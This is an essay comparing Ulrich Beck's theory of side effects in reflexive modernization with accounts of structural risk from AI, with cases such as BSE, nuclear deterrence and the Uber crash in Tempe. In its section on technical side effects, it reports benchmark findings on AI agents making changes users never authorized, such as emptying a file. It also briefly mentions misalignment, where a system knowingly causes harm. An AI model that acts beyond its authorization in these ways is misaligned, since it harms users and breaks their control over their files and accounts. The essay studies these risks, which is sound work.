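# Unintended side effects in Ulrich Beck's theory of reflexive modernization, compared with structural risk from AI

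## The two accounts, and what would count as the same causal pattern

Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) was a German sociologist who argued that modern societies now change mainly through the unintended side effects of their own success. Structural risk from artificial intelligence is a more recent idea from AI governance. It holds that AI can do great harm through the incentives people face when they build and use it, even if nobody misuses it and no system malfunctions. The two ideas sound similar, and they may describe the same causal pattern in different settings. The resemblance may also be superficial, in which case little that is true of one need be true of the other.

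### Beck's side effects

In *Risk Society*, first published in German as *Risikogesellschaft* (1986), Beck (1992) reasons from a historical analogy. In the nineteenth century, modernization dissolved feudal society and produced industrial society. Now it is dissolving industrial society and producing another kind of modern society. Industrial society leaves the stage without a revolution, "via the back stairs of side effects", and the upheavals on the way come from the success of modernization, not from its crisis. In this usage, a side effect (*Nebenfolge*) is a consequence that was not the aim of an action or institution, or that reached further than anyone intended.

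In *Ulrich Beck*, Wilson (2015) gives the German conflict over nuclear power as a typical case. Industrial capitalism created a new kind of danger. The welfare state, which dealt with labour-market risks, could not deal with it adequately, and the Greens and a wider protest movement emerged to challenge nuclear power. Beck is less interested in the direct damage (a first-order side effect) than in how that damage then affects institutions (a second-order side effect).

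The German edition sold some 60,000 copies in its first five years, as very few works of post-war social science have. Beck says in the preface that the book is not an empirical study. He calls part of the argument "projective social theory" and admits that it lacks methodological safeguards.

In *Risk Society*, Beck wrote of "classical" and "reflexive" modernization; he later called the two stages first and second modernity. First modernity is industrial society in its nation-state form, at its height around the 1960s. Beck (2016), in *Varieties of Second Modernity and the Cosmopolitan Vision*, a lecture from 2010, associates it with the welfare state, the nuclear family and risks that an insurer can calculate and cover. The side effects turn that society into second modernity. Its typical dangers are "manufactured uncertainties" such as climate change. They come from human decisions, no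 insurer can price them, and no individual can opt out of them. Calhoun (2010), in *Beck, Asia and second modernity*, describes the change as a break with the institutions of first modernity (states, parties, unions, business enterprises) while its core principles, for Calhoun chiefly the market economy, continue. By 2010 Beck held that the whole sequence describes Europe's path, not a universal one.

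### Accident, misuse and structure

The AI side of the comparison starts from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), who distinguish accident, misuse and structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Accident risk is harm from an AI system that behaves in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse risk is harm from a person who uses a system wrongly, for instance to run a phishing campaign with faked voices. Structural risk comes from the incentives and environment in which people build and use AI, more than from any one actor's malice or error. Newer schemes divide the risks a little differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks", which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*,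 a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, in effect split accidents into misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where the system does not know it is causing harm. They keep a structural category for harms that arise between many parties and that a change in one person or one system would not have prevented. Both documents state that their categories overlap. The report's "systemic" risks are also not quite the same as structural risks, because they are defined by how widely AI is deployed rather than by the dynamics between actors.

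### Why compare them at all

Both accounts explain bad outcomes that nobody wanted and that arise while things work as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system of 1914 as an example. On a prominent reading, which historians still dispute, its interlocking schedules forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization and so contributed to the outbreak and scope of the First World War. The railways worked as their planners intended. Beck makes a similar claim about a whole social order.

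Beck counts climate change among the manufactured uncertainties, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe list it with segregation and war as an outcome that can occur without anyone intending it. Both accounts also treat malice separately. In a lecture on world risk society, Beck distinguished ecological and financial dangers, which are side effects, from terrorism, which is intentional catastrophe. This is roughly the distinction between structural risk and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want social scientists and historians to join the study of AI risk because these scholars know how unwanted outcomes happen. The same reason would support drawing on Beck, whom they do not mention.

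### The other "side effects"

The shared vocabulary can mislead, because technical AI safety has used the term "side effects" in its own sense for a decade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in the way. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The fault lies in the objective function, the formula that scores the robot's performance. Because the formula covers only the box, the robot will wreck its surroundings for even a tiny advantage.

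A designer can't list in advance everything a robot might break, so Amodei and colleagues look for a general penalty on disturbing the environment. The crudest version penalizes the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀. A robot with that penalty would resist every change, including changes that people make. A better version compares the future under the robot's plan with the future in which the robot stands still. With either penalty, the problem is still treated as an accident, because one designer wrote the wrong objective and a better one would prevent the damage.

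Researchers now measure this failure in working agents. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, describe a task in which a coding agent must write a script that appends a second file to a first and can safely be run twice. The agent does this by emptying the second file, which the user never asked it to touch. On 150 tasks of this kind, frontier agents did what the user wanted about 95% of the time, but did so without causing the harm only 37% of the time. The 37% figure should not be read as an estimate for everyday coding, because Chen and colleagues built the benchmark from tasks on which weaker agents had already caused the harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The agent made a change that the user had not authorized in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Many of these changes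 occurred when the request was ambiguous, where the rate was 38.8%, compared with 8.4% in the other runs.

Beck's concept is different. An emptied file is one agent's error on one job, and someone can correct it there. Beck's side effects come from whole institutions doing their work, and there is no single objective to rewrite. Amodei and colleagues overlap with Beck once, when they remark that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, costs that fall on people other than those who decide on an activity, but they do not extend the idea to markets or states.

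### Five questions

To compare two causal accounts, it helps to cut each of them into the same links. Five questions will do it, for a theory or for a single incident:

1. What did the actors aim at?
2. What did they know?
3. What turned their actions into harm?
4. What did the harm do next?
5. What intervention would have stopped it?

An answer to the first question has to say whose aim is at issue, and at which step. Calhoun objects that Beck and a co-author, Edgar Grande, describe Western modernization itself as unintended. People built its markets and later dismantled its regulations on purpose, after long public argument, although they did not intend many of the consequences.

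The second question is needed because "unintended" covers at least three different states of mind. The actors may have been unable to foresee the harm, they may have ignored warnings, or they may have expected the harm, disliked it and gone ahead anyway. Better information helps in the first case, may help in the second, and does little in the third.

The third question, which asks for the mechanism, matters most. A useful answer is specific enough that a reader can tell which change would have removed the harm. "Many people acted and the results combined badly" is too general, because it is true of nearly everything that goes wrong in a society.

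The fourth question is whether the harm has effects beyond the people it hurts, such as discrediting an authority, closing a market or bringing down a government.

The fifth question then works as a check on the third. Zwetsloot and Dafoe sort their own categories this way. Someone who looks for misuse will want to change a malicious individual's motives or access, and someone who looks for accidents will want a more careful engineer. In a structural case, either change would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set off the slide. The question is what would have worked if someone could have carried it out. If a remedy fails because nobody has the power to impose it, as often happens between states, that failure is no evidence about the mechanism.

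### Three grades of match

Two accounts can match in three grades, each of which includes the one before:

- The same outline: in both, harm comes about without intent. Only the first question needs to get the same answer.
- The same mechanism: the same thing produces the harm, so the third question gets the same answer and the fifth bears it out.
- The same whole chain: the same mechanism leads on to the same later course, so the fourth question agrees as well.

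What the actors know matters from the second grade upward, because finding out about a process stops it if it depends on ignorance but may not stop it if incentives drive it.

What a reader can infer depends on how closely the two accounts match. If they share only an outline, almost nothing follows. If they share a mechanism, a remedy that worked for one kind of risk is worth trying on the other. If they share the whole causal chain, Beck's claims about what happens to institutions after the harm become predictions about AI, which events could support or refute.

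Even busy traffic meets the first grade. MIT's *Traffic Modeling* studies phantom jams, which form without an accident, roadworks or bottleneck. It cites an experiment, published in 2008, in which Sugiyama and colleagues spaced 22 cars equally around a circular road 230 metres long and told the drivers to hold their spacing and speed. Small disturbances grew until a cluster of jammed cars appeared and travelled backwards around the ring. Jams also form in the MIT group's equations, where every driver follows the same rules. Dense traffic moves more slowly, and drivers need time to adjust to it. Above a critical density, these two effects outweigh the drivers' habit of braking early, and any small disturbance grows.

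Nobody wanted that traffic jam, no car broke down, and no driver did anything wrong. In these respects it resembles both the end of industrial society in Beck's theory and a war that AI makes more likely by destabilizing nuclear deterrence. This resemblance doesn't mean that a theory of ring roads explains either one.

Even two traffic jams can have different mechanisms. Suppose every family leaves at seven on the first morning of the school holidays to beat the traffic, and they all get stuck in it. From the air this queue might look just like the phantom jam, but here the drivers' reactions hardly matter. The road fills because every family makes the same choice, which helps each of them only if the others leave later. Driver-assistance equipment that smooths acceleration and braking, which MIT suggests could make phantom jams less likely, would do little for a road with too many cars on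 it. A toll on early departures would relieve both jams by thinning the traffic, and so would a ban on driving. A remedy that works on only one jam is therefore good evidence that the mechanisms differ, but one that works on both does little to show that they are the same.

What happens afterwards can also differ, even when the mechanism is the same. A phantom jam that clears by noon may have no lasting effect beyond some wasted fuel. If the same jam formed every weekday for ten years, a transport minister might lose the job and the city might rethink who may drive into the centre. Only the second case begins to resemble the histories Beck describes.

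## How side effects change society in Beck's theory

Beck's histories rest on the claim that side effects have replaced instrumental rationality, the deliberate choice of efficient means to a chosen end, as the motor of social change. He argues this in *The Reinvention of Politics*, which appeared in English in 1997. People still plan, invent and legislate, but most of the changes that remake their institutions are unplanned.

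An "unintended" side effect in Beck's theory can be partly intended. In a 2004 book of conversations with Johannes Willms, he says that people often meant to produce these effects, but with a narrower scope.

The post-war welfare state is a good example, which *Nebenfolgen* (Böschen, Kratzer and May, 2006) traces through Beck's writings. The welfare state's founders wanted to protect people against hardship, and they largely succeeded. But people with a secure income depend less on their class and relatives and more on how they fare individually in the labour market, a change Beck calls individualization. The founders did not intend to loosen family ties, but the security they wanted to provide had that effect.

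Sociologists had long known that unplanned consequences did much to shape modern society. Max Weber traced the spirit of capitalism to Protestant reformers who had not intended to create it, and whose religious way of life it dissolved. In Beck's theory, the side effects instead disrupt institutions that are already modern, and the usual modern remedies (more science, more democracy, freer markets) no longer reliably solve the resulting problems.

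### From the herd to the ministry

Beck uses BSE, or "mad cow disease", a fatal brain disease of cattle, to explain the step from first-order to second-order side effects. In a passage that Böschen and colleagues quote, he asks which officials, authorities and markets the disease "electrifies", throws into question and perhaps brings down, and what turbulence then spreads through the centres of economic and political life. He sets aside the disease's effects on animals and people.

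In the British case, feed makers had been adding rendered cattle remains to cattle feed as a cheap source of protein, and BSE spread through the feed. The first-order harm was sick animals and, later, sick people, since infected beef can cause variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease. The British government announced this link in 1996, which set off the first of two major disruptions of European beef markets, according to *Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE)* (Fox and Peterson 2002). The second came in late 2000, after Germany discovered home-grown cases.

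The BSE crisis led to the slaughter of 3.3 million cattle in Britain and an estimated loss of £3.7 billion, according to *BSE crisis and food safety regulation* by Matthias Beck (not Ulrich Beck), Kewell and Asenova (2007). It also led to the end of the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, which a public inquiry had heavily criticized for its lack of openness.

The cattle disease led to the abolition of a ministry that had duties both to the food industry and to public health. IRGC (2018), a case study from the International Risk Governance Council, concludes that these conflicting duties probably contributed to the ministry's optimistic view of the danger to people, because a more pessimistic view would have hurt the industry. The state veterinary service and the central veterinary laboratory answered to the same ministry and shared its interests. The Department of Health, whose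 main concern was public health, favoured precautions.

While beef seemed safe, one ministry could serve both farmers and consumers with little conflict. The disease made the two duties visibly incompatible, and the government eventually separated them. A new Food Standards Agency took over food safety in 2000, and a new department took over most of the ministry's other work a year later. In Beck's terms, the dead cattle are the first-order side effect, and the collapse of the beef market and the end of the ministry are second-order side effects.

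The disease also affected organizations far from any infected herd. *BSE as an organizational construction* compares five business associations in the German meat industry. Each described the risk in terms of its own members' supply problems. The main organizations tried to cope by closing off local markets in various ways. One association existed because of the crisis and handled the public argument about BSE.

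The German government promised to turn away from factory farming, but mostly small steps followed. Peter Oosterveer compared the political responses in Britain, the Netherlands, France and Germany, and thought it went too far to conclude that a new, reflexive politics of risk had arrived. One modest case does not necessarily count against Beck's theory. As Böschen and colleagues read him, first-order effects have to accumulate and keep recurring before they affect a society's basic institutions. But Beck does not specify how many such effects are needed, so it is hard to say how many modest cases would count against him.

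### Two ways for an institution to fail

A side effect can stop an institution from doing its job. Beck's favourite example is private insurance. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 houses worth £200,000 each, and one in a thousand burns down in an average year. The insurer can expect about 100 fires a year and £20 million in claims. It can cover those claims by charging £200 per house, plus something for costs and profit.

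To calculate fire risk, an insurer needs a long record of past fires, a ceiling on the damage, and fires that mostly happen independently of one another. A nuclear meltdown meets none of these conditions. There are few past cases, the damage may exceed the insurer's entire capital, and everyone in the region claims at once. *World at Risk* includes delocalization and incalculability among the characteristics of global risks in general, so the insurer's calculation fails for many risks besides nuclear reactors.

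Böschen and colleagues call this a functional crisis. An institution meets a hazard that it can't handle with its existing methods, and it may have to reorganize even if there is no public outcry. For example, if insurers refuse to cover a power station, a government that still wants it has to find another arrangement. Many governments responded by limiting the operator's liability and agreeing to cover part of the remaining loss themselves.

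An institution can also keep working but lose people's trust through public conflict, which leads to a legitimation crisis. Those who take a decision, those who profit from it and those who may suffer from it have opposing interests. Their conflict can grow largely independently of the size of the danger, and people argue about the expected catastrophe before anyone has taken the decision that might cause it. Böschen and colleagues mention the German debate about "electrosmog", the radiation from phone masts and power lines. Such a debate can put a regulator under pressure even where researchers have found little evidence of harm.

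In Beck's earlier work, the two crises form a sequence in which an institution stops coping and then loses its authority. Later texts from his circle treat them as two readings of the side-effect thesis, each with its own dynamics. The difference matters for testing or using the theory because the two crises may need different remedies. State backing might rescue an insurer from a functional crisis, but it would do little for a ministry that the public suspects of hiding bad news. The ministry might benefit from openness, although that won't make a meltdown insurable.

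In the BSE case, the ministry both failed to protect consumers and lost their confidence, and each failure made the other worse. We can't tell from a single case whether either would have been enough on its own. Böschen and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the project, complain that its users apply the concept of side effects inconsistently. As a result, they say, the theory can't explain change in a new way, as it claims to, and its critics have no precise definition to test their objections against.

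### Reflexivity without reflection

In Beck's theory, "reflexive" means something closer to a reflex than to careful thought. *Reflexivity* is a society's unintended confrontation with the effects of its own activity, and it can go on for decades without anybody noticing. It differs from *reflection*, which is deliberate, public thought about those effects. The French sociologist Bruno Latour stressed in a 2003 commentary on Beck's work that reflexivity brings no increase in control, "only a heightened awareness that mastery is impossible".

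Reflexivity makes reflection possible but does not guarantee it. A case from Saxony, described by Gill (1999) in *Reflexive Modernisierung und technisch-industriell erzeugte Umweltprobleme*, shows the difference. In the mid-nineteenth century, the state's silver smelters adopted new techniques that produced more harmful smoke, which damaged the surrounding farms and forests. So far this is reflexivity in a physical sense, since one branch of the economy was harming others.

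Then the farmers and foresters protested. Experts in mining argued with experts in forestry, and each side saw the part of the problem its discipline had taught it to look for. Between 1850 and 1870 the matter came before both chambers of the Saxon parliament seven times. The state forest administration even got the state smelting administration to close a large plant for a while. In the end the authorities paid compensation, set limits on emissions, required filters and built ever taller chimneys, which spread the poison thinly over a larger area.

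The smelter case already contains nearly everything in Beck's account of the present: a successful industry, harm that nobody wanted, quarrelling experts and an embarrassed state. Gill concludes that the process is older than Beck suggests, and that Beck uses "reflexivity" sometimes for the natural event (smoke kills trees) and sometimes for the social one (foresters complain). Gill keeps the two apart, which is surely right for a causal account, because dead trees lead to a petition only if somebody notices them, works out the cause and has enough standing to complain. Victims who depended on the smelter for their wages often put up with the smoke.

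The sociologist Richard Münch made a related objection, that modern people have reflected on modernity from the start. Beck and Lau (2005), in *Theorie und Empirie reflexiver Modernisierung*, reply that he has mistaken reflexivity for reflection. They accept that first modernity also produced doubts and ambiguities, but argue that scientists and officials could keep turning these back into certainties and clear rules, relying on a general faith in progress. The tall chimney is a good example, since it looked like a solution and partly was one for the neighbours. Beck and Lau think that doubts are now harder to settle in this way because side effects have made people lose that faith.

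That is a claim about a difference of degree, and a historian could dispute where to draw the line. Gill concluded in 1999 that science, law, business and politics had difficulty dealing with environmental risk, but that the basic institutions of modernity had not yet undergone an essential break.

### Old principles, new institutions

In Beck's theory, side effects undermine modernity's basic institutions but not its basic principles, so the society that follows is still modern. This distinguishes Beck from postmodernists. A basic principle is a lasting demand, for instance that people who make decisions must be able to give reasons for them. A basic institution is a particular period's way of meeting such a demand. For example, the nation-state is an institution based on the principle of statehood, and other forms of state could replace it.

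Other principles on Beck and Lau's list are equality, earning one's living by paid work, and some kind of boundary between nature and society. Beck and Lau hypothesize that the principles grow stronger over time and that this breaks the institutions. In first modernity, some arrangements were exempt from the demands made of others. People demanded reasons for the power of kings and guilds, but much less often for the authority of husbands and scientific experts or for national borders. As modernization continues, people demand reasons for these arrangements too.

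For a long time, defenders of the family with a male breadwinner and a wife at home could avoid justifying it by calling it natural. Once people apply the principle of equality to the household, that answer stops working. The arrangement becomes one option among several, and those who want to keep it must argue for it. They may well win the argument in their own home, but they can't return to a time when the arrangement needed no defense.

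Many of these institutions depend on sharp distinctions, such as those between work and leisure, citizen and foreigner, or natural and man-made. Beck and Lau call this the logic of either/or, and they think its most important use may be to assign responsibility. No one has to answer for a flood that is an act of nature, but somebody might if human emissions made it worse. An official who has to decide about compensation still needs a line between the two, but can't simply rely on scientists to draw it, because they may disagree or give a range. When a boundary blurs, such decisions become harder to make and more open to challenge.

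The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed a useful test of how radical this change is. It would be a radical discontinuity only if modern principles, applied to themselves, undermined those same principles. Otherwise it is a discontinuity within modernity. Beck and Lau choose the second, more modest description, which is easier to defend. But if the principles are abstract enough, they will survive almost any event, and it will be true of nearly every large reform that the institutions changed while the principles continued. The claim is informative only if somebody decides which principles and institutions count before looking at the evidence.

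### Side effects of side effects

Beck and Lau expect a change in one institution to spread to others, because the institutions of first modernity supported one another. The nuclear family, the standard full-time job, the welfare state and the nation-state each relied on the others being in place. This made the whole arrangement stable in ordinary times, but it also meant that a change in one part caused problems in others.

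Suppose a pension system assumes that one person per household will work full-time for forty years and that the marriage will last. More divorces and part-time jobs leave some people with too small a pension, although the pension office has changed nothing and made no mistake. Parliament then has to rewrite the rules, and the new rules change what it costs to leave a marriage or a job. Beck and Lau describe a similar loop between private life and work. As people live more individual lives, the nuclear family weakens as the norm. More flexible labour markets partly force people into such lives, and living this way makes those markets more flexible still. Beck and Lau cite Hartz IV, the German reform of unemployment benefits that took effect in 2005.

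Technological hazards spread the same way. When a new risk crosses borders, a national government can't prevent it by national means, so an industry's side effect becomes a problem for the nation-state as an institution. Beck and Lau call these further consequences "side effects of side effects". The change can spread through the whole society without anyone pushing it, because each institution adjusts to problems in a neighboring one and its adjustment creates problems for the next.

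Coupling also explains how Beck can get from a limited cause to such a large result. If side effects stayed within their fields, they would lead to many separate reforms but not to a change from one kind of society to another. The grand version of the theory therefore depends on coupling, which Beck and Lau treat as an expectation that still needs evidence.

### Causes other than side effects

*The Reinvention of Politics* makes the side effect the motor. By 2005 there were several motors. In a footnote, Beck and Lau list the forms of what they call meta-change, meaning change in the basic institutions themselves:

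- Unintended side effects of simple modernization, such as new technological risks.
- Catch-up modernization, which reaches structures that first modernity had shielded, such as the nuclear family, women's distance from the labour market and the nation-state.
- Reflection on the foundations of rationality, as when philosophers of science question what makes science reliable.
- The multiplication of basic distinctions, such as healthy and ill or war and peace, as a side effect of modernization.

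The authors describe only the first and last items as side effects. Catch-up modernization may involve a lot of deliberate action. Women who demanded equal access to jobs knew what they wanted, even if they did not foresee all the consequences. And philosophers who question the foundations of science are engaged in reflection, which Beck carefully distinguishes from reflexivity.

Some changes, such as population trends and continuing rationalization inside organizations, are also excluded because they take place within the institutional structure of first modernity. The list makes the theory more believable, since the large changes since the 1960s are unlikely to all have a single kind of cause. But it also weakens the theory, because a changed institution no longer counts as evidence for the side-effect thesis unless the researcher can rule out the other items on the list. Rustin argues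 in *Incomplete Modernity* for a rival explanation missing from the list, that the driving force is the instrumental rationality of capital.

### The Munich research programme

Beck tried to get the theory tested. From July 1999 the German Research Foundation funded a collaborative research centre on reflexive modernization, SFB 536, involving four universities in the Munich area. Its sociologists worked with historians, lawyers, economists, political scientists, psychologists and philosophers. The centre had about sixteen empirical projects in three fields: knowledge, science and technology; individuals, ways of life and work; and economy, politics and history.

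In the first field, the researchers found that science had itself become a source of uncertainty. Institutions still had to make decisions, so they relied on political procedures and moral criteria where scientific ones could not settle a question. One of Beck and Lau's examples is the definition of death. Doctors now use both brain death and the death of the heart, in different parts of medicine. Experts had disagreed about the moment of death before, but they had assumed that science could in principle set a single definition for all of medicine.

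The projects on individuals and work found that people had stopped following one standard path through family and career and were putting together their own arrangements from old and new elements. They had to keep renegotiating the boundaries of family, friendship and working hours, but the projects did not find a general collapse of social ties. In the economic projects, companies were bringing market pressures inside the firm, which made it harder for employees to separate work from the rest of life and weakened collective representation.

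Beck and Lau find that institutions respond in a surprisingly uniform way. At first they have to hold on to the old order. They then have trouble making decisions and saying who is responsible. Some try to restore the old boundaries by force of will, and others look for arrangements that allow for ambiguity.

The research also changed the theory. The group had at first expected new institutions to replace old ones, but kept finding the two together in its projects. For example, the standard full-time job survives, but other forms of employment now count as normal too. German abortion law accommodates two opposed moral positions by combining a general prohibition with exceptions. The group found no case of complete disorder, where every option counts the same and nobody has a criterion for choosing. Boundaries rarely disappeared completely, although this nearly happened in sport where no test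 could detect a doping drug. Beck and Lau therefore gave up the thesis of a radical break, and left open whether the new mixtures are stable or temporary.

The Munich researchers dropped one of their main claims because of what they found. This suggests that it is too harsh to call reflexive modernization too abstract to be testable even in principle, a complaint reported in an encyclopedia entry on the concept. But the researchers mainly tested a description of how institutions look now, and the thesis about causes is harder to test with such a design.

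The sixteen projects started from an existing theory and shared its vocabulary, so they did not provide independent evidence. The first entry in Research Center 536's *Selected Bibliography* (2017) is a book that Beck wrote with Anthony Giddens and Scott Lash in 1994, five years before the centre opened. Beck and Lau say they chose the metaphor of the "boundary" because it lets them view very different facts from one angle. That is a reasonable way to organize a large programme, but some of the uniformity they found may come from the metaphor.

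It is also hard to tell cause from effect. Böschen and colleagues illustrate this with Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, who studied how individualization, the division of labour and social solidarity are connected. One can read him as saying that individualization led to the division of labour and so to a new solidarity, or that the division of labour came first. The same observations fit either order, and the choice depends on what one already believes about the structure of modern society. Studying many fields at a single point in time can't settle the direction of causation. A researcher would want dates, to see whether the hazard came before the reform, and comparisons, such as two similar regulators of which only one had to deal with a scandal.

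Beck and Lau expect uncertainty in one field to cause uncertainty in others, and they see first signs of this in the results. They acknowledge that the largest gap is the lack of demonstrated links across fields. They write that reflexive modernization would be more than a sum of many separate developments only if someone could demonstrate these links.

### How could anyone prove it?

In the title of his commentary, Latour asks whether "re-modernization" is occurring and how to prove it. The question was awkward for him because he had argued in *We Have Never Been Modern* (1991) that modern people never kept nature and society apart in practice and only described their world as if they did. If this is right, a researcher who finds blurred boundaries today may have found nothing new, because the mixtures were always there and only people's willingness to admit to them has changed.

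Beck and Lau report that discussions with Latour at a workshop in 2000 brought the two positions closer. They still object that a society can't do without boundaries altogether, because it could then hold people responsible for everything or for nothing. But they concede much of Latour's historical point. Their own researchers kept finding exceptions to the neat categories of first modernity. Families were no tidier in feudal Europe, where early deaths produced many stepfamilies and many children were born outside marriage.

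In Beck's theory, the sign of this change is that institutions recognise cases they once treated as exceptions. In first modernity, society treated irregular families as deviations, or as leftovers that would disappear in time. Since the second half of the twentieth century, the law has increasingly accepted them, in the rules on divorce, inheritance, children's rights and same-sex couples. A sceptic can check for this change by choosing a distinction, such as family and non-family, and comparing how the law handled doubtful cases in 1960 with how it handles them now. If the law still treats them as deviations, the change has not happened in that field.

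The test can show that an institution has changed, and it meets Latour's worry reasonably well, because a new inheritance law changes who gets the house, not only how things are described. But the test does not identify what caused the change. Same-sex couples gained legal recognition largely because they and their allies campaigned for it. To attribute the change to a side effect, a researcher would also have to show that something nobody was campaigning for had already made the old rule hard to apply or defend.

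## How incentives produce harm in accounts of structural AI risk

Accounts of structural AI risk, like Beck's theory, trace harm to something nobody was trying to bring about. Beck starts with institutions and how their success affects other institutions, while accounts of structural risk start with a choice facing a person, company or government and explain what makes the dangerous option look sensible.

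Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that explanations based on accident or misuse tend to cover only the last step of the causal chain, where a system behaved oddly or a person abused it. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, and somebody could have intervened earlier.

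Their comparison with an avalanche makes the same point, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives a practical reason for it. Many different hikers might set off an avalanche on a steep trail, so a plan that relies on managing hikers has to stop every one of them, while a gentler trail makes them all safer.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that AI can change the situation in which people make decisions, and that this situation can also change how people build and use AI.

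### When caution becomes expensive

Accounts of structural AI risk use nuclear deterrence as their main example of AI changing the situation states face. A state deters an attack by ensuring that enough of its weapons would survive to strike back, which strategists call a second-strike capability. AI, combined with other new technology, might let a rival track missiles, submarines and command systems that used to be safe. A government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself.

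To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government rates the loss from a full nuclear attack at 100 and believes its rival will attack with probability *p*. If both arsenals can survive a first strike, attacking brings full retaliation and a loss of 100, while waiting brings an average loss of 100*p*. Waiting is better unless the rival is certain to attack. Now suppose new tracking technology lets an attacker destroy most of the other side's weapons, reducing the loss from attacking first to 60. The average loss from waiting is still 100*p*, so attacking becomes the less terrible choice once *p* exceeds 0.6. The rival can make the same calculation, so each government's fear gives the other more reason to attack, which raises *p* for both.

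Neither government has become more aggressive, and no computer has malfunctioned. If war came, it might be fought without AI. A calmer leader would help only if that leader estimated *p* to be lower, whereas any leader would face less pressure if the weapons became hard to find again. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible the scenario is.

They expect similar pressure in cyber operations, where states already have reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis. They also list economic harms. AI may favour big companies if it brings increasing returns to scale, make replacing workers with capital more attractive, and erode privacy by making personal data easier to collect and sell.

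These examples involve different mechanisms. In the nuclear case, each side acts out of fear of what the other will do. In the privacy case, a company gains by collecting too much data while other people bear the harm. The two problems therefore need different remedies, such as better-hidden submarines for the first and a privacy law for the second. Because "structural risk" covers a family of mechanisms, anyone who compares it with Beck's theory has to say which one they mean.

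### The railways of 1914

In the railway account of the First World War, timetables play the role that tracking technology plays in the nuclear example. A government might want to call up part of its army as a warning. If the schedules interlock, trains for a partial call-up will disrupt the plan for a full one, so the government has to choose between doing nothing and mobilizing everything. Its neighbours can't easily tell full mobilization from preparation for an attack, and waiting is risky because they need time to move their own troops. Governments that mostly wanted to defend themselves could therefore end up in a general war.

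Zwetsloot and Dafoe use this disputed account only as an illustration. It depends on whether more flexible railways would have prevented the war or kept it smaller. If ministers wanted a war anyway, or if generals could have redrawn the timetables but preferred not to, the timetables were closer to an excuse than a cause. The example makes the mechanism easy to understand, but it is poor evidence that the mechanism has ever started a war.

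### A death in Tempe

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a crash in Tempe, Arizona, to illustrate how existing pressures shape the way people build AI. On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, writing in February 2019, the car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. In their account, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

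Nine months later, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report supports some of this story and complicates the rest.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, so the commentators who blamed the car's perception were partly right.

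The "emergency brake" was two systems. The car, a Volvo, had factory-installed automatic braking that switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber both said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

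Uber's own software could also brake, but when it detected an emergency it held off for one second because the engineers worried about false alarms. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash by then, the software did not brake hard even to make the crash less severe.

The NTSB identified the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The agency traced several contributing factors to an inadequate safety culture at Uber's unit. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing while impaired and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

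None of its findings concerns competitors, the chief executive or anyone's career, but this doesn't refute Zwetsloot and Dafoe. The worry about false alarms is compatible with their account, because a car that brakes for no reason would look bad to an executive, but it is equally compatible with ordinary engineering caution.

The NTSB's facts include better evidence of commercial pressure. In the autumn of 2017, Uber went from two operators per car to one, which let it put more test cars on the road. After the crash, its engineers worked with Volvo to resolve the radar conflict by changing a frequency and settling which system had priority. So the incompatibility was real, but people could fix it once they had a strong enough reason. Incentives might explain why nobody had fixed it earlier, but the investigation did not establish the reason.

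### Is "structural" a kind of risk or a way of looking at one?

Clarke and Whittlestone treat structure primarily as a perspective, which involves looking for incentives that make even competent and well-intentioned people more likely to do something harmful. One can look at any risk this way, including accidents and misuse. They list the Uber crash among "AI risks with structural causes" and add that it was also partly an accident. (They mistakenly say that a passenger died.) In the same category, they include stories in which competition leads capable, well-meaning companies to hand more and more control to AI systems.

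If structure is a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Yet Krueger (2023), who also dislikes the word "accident" for these harms, writes in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Clarke and Whittlestone would replace this with questions that have better answers: how important are structural causes for a particular risk, and how much would changing incentives reduce it compared with other measures?

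They accept that someone could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but they think its borders would be vague. In a later comment under the article, one of them doubted that defining such a category was worthwhile, because things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and it is unclear what it would mean for a harm to be "mostly" due to incentives.

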